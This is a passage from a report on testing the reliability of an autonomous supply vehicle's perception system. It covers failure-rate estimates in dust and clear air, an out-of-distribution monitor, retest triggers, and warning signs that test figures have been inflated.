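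A less drastic measure is a monitor, a separate program that flags images unlike those in the training set. Suppose the vehicle slows to walking pace whenever the monitor flags its images, and at that pace perception errors no longer cause failures. The monitor flags 90 percent of dusty driving and 2 percent of clear driving. If the detector is no more likely to fail in the dusty driving that the monitor misses than in the dusty driving it flags, the vehicle's MTBF in the dustier region rises from 11 hours to about 31. However, the vehicle spends 46 percent of its time there at walking pace.

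However, the monitor may miss the scenes in which the detector fails. If the monitor flags only half of the dusty scenes in which the detector would cause a failure, the MTBF is about 17 hours, even though the monitor flags 90 percent of dusty driving. The plan should therefore set a goal for the share of the detector's failures that the monitor catches. Measuring that share precisely takes many failures. If the monitor had flagged four of the five failures in dust, the 95 percent interval would run from 28 to 99 percent.

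The plan also needs triggers for retesting. Under the AI manual, program managers must set criteria for testing after the system enters service. Test organizations must make it possible to detect changes in the input data promptly and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. The supply vehicle might use the following triggers.

| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New weights, confidence threshold or image-processing code | Run the regression suite and the independent dataset, then drive in clear air and dust |
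| New camera, lens or mounting position | Collect new recordings, because the old ones no longer match the camera's output |
| The monitor's share of flagged images doubles in a month | Review a sample of recordings and look for a new condition |
| Two perception failures within 100 hours of clear air | Restrict speed and investigate; consider returning to the previous version |
| A unit expects more dust than the plan assumed | Recalculate the vehicle's MTBF before approving the missions |
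| Operations move to a new region | Drive a sample of its routes before relying on the old rates |

The trigger of two failures in 100 hours is deliberately sensitive. If the true rate is one failure per 360 hours, the trigger has about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in any 100 hours. A fleet that drives thousands of hours will have some false alarms, so the program needs enough staff to investigate them.

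Retests also have to be quick. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that prioritizes speed in AI development. A program that needs three months to check each new detector will probably come under pressure to skip the check. Overnight replays and a short list of required drives are easier to defend.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer should be suspicious if reliability improves at the same time as the tests get easier. Suppose the program drives another 400 hours with version A and avoids dust altogether. The expected number of failures would fall from 16 to about 11, and the MTBF would rise from 25 hours to 36, even though the system hasn't changed. To check for this, the reviewer needs the hours and encounters in each condition for both periods.

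The program could get the same increase by rescoring the original test. If managers remove the five failures in dust because retraining has "fixed" them, 11 failures remain and the MTBF rises to about 36 hours. The evidence for that fix is 40 hours of driving in dust, during which the new version failed twice. If the program reports a projected MTBF, it should label the figure as projected and report the original failure count with it.

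Pooling versions can hide a bad update. Suppose a later detector, version C, has three perception failures in its first 60 hours of clear air. The pooled record for versions A, B and C is then four failures in 480 hours, an MTBF of 120 hours, while version C alone has an MTBF of 20 hours. On a long enough pooled curve, nobody would notice the three failures. They are too few for a precise estimate of version C's MTBF, but they are more than enough reason to stop and investigate.

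Other signs call for a specific request.

| Warning sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The planning and tracking curves use different definitions of failure | Both curves under one definition |
| The plan gives a fix effectiveness without a source | The retest results or the earlier program behind the number |
| The program reports a condition with no failures as safe | The hours, encounters and confidence interval for that condition |
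| The operating envelope shrinks as the MTBF rises | The share of planned missions that the vehicle may still perform |
| The accuracy figures come from the developers' own test images | Results on the independent dataset |
| Every new version passes the regression suite | The date when testers last added cases, and a list of who can see them |
| Scorers exclude more failures than before | Each excluded event, with the reason |

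Each of these signs means that the headline figure no longer measures the same thing as before, so the reviewer can't treat an increase as reliability growth. None of them proves that a program is hiding something. Testers may have avoided dust because the range had a wet spring, and a narrower envelope may be a sensible safety measure.

### The case for a single number

A senior official could object that this detail makes the decision harder. The requirement has one threshold, the budget has one line for spare parts, and the official has to approve the vehicle or send it back. With four rows and four wide intervals, a program can always find a row that supports its case. It can also keep dividing the data until no row has enough failures to show that the vehicle falls short.

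The objection is partly right. A decision maker should get one figure for the whole vehicle, and the program shouldn't be free to choose it. But the 25-hour figure describes a vehicle that spends a tenth of its time in dust, and if anyone chose that mix, it was the people who scheduled the tests. If the requirement were 20 hours, the vehicle would appear to pass, even though the best estimate for the region where the unit will use it is 11 hours.

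The Pentagon can already set the mix of operating conditions in the operational mode summary and mission profile, the official version of the operating profile, which Manual 5000.100 lists among the documents that feed into a test plan. If that document gives the expected share of dusty operations before testing begins, analysts can combine the rows into one MTBF but can't pick a convenient weighting. The calculation takes a minute, and anyone can repeat it for a different region.

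A single MTBF is enough for a depot that orders spare parts, but a commander planning one supply run needs separate figures for clear air and dust. If failure rates are constant within each condition, the vehicle has about an 89 percent chance of finishing a four-hour run without a failure in clear air, but only 55 percent in dust. The test's overall MTBF implies 85 percent for both.

Missed people also need their own threshold, because hardware improvements could otherwise offset them in the vehicle's MTBF. The engineering instruction allows more than one threshold, since it calls for a planning curve for each. The program could set a separate limit on missed people per encounter and refuse to relax it in exchange for any other gain.

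The official's summary can still fit on one line: "MTBF 11 hours, interval 6 to 24, half of operations in dust, detector version A." The table should be on the same page, because it shows that perception in dust would cause about 70 percent of the failures.
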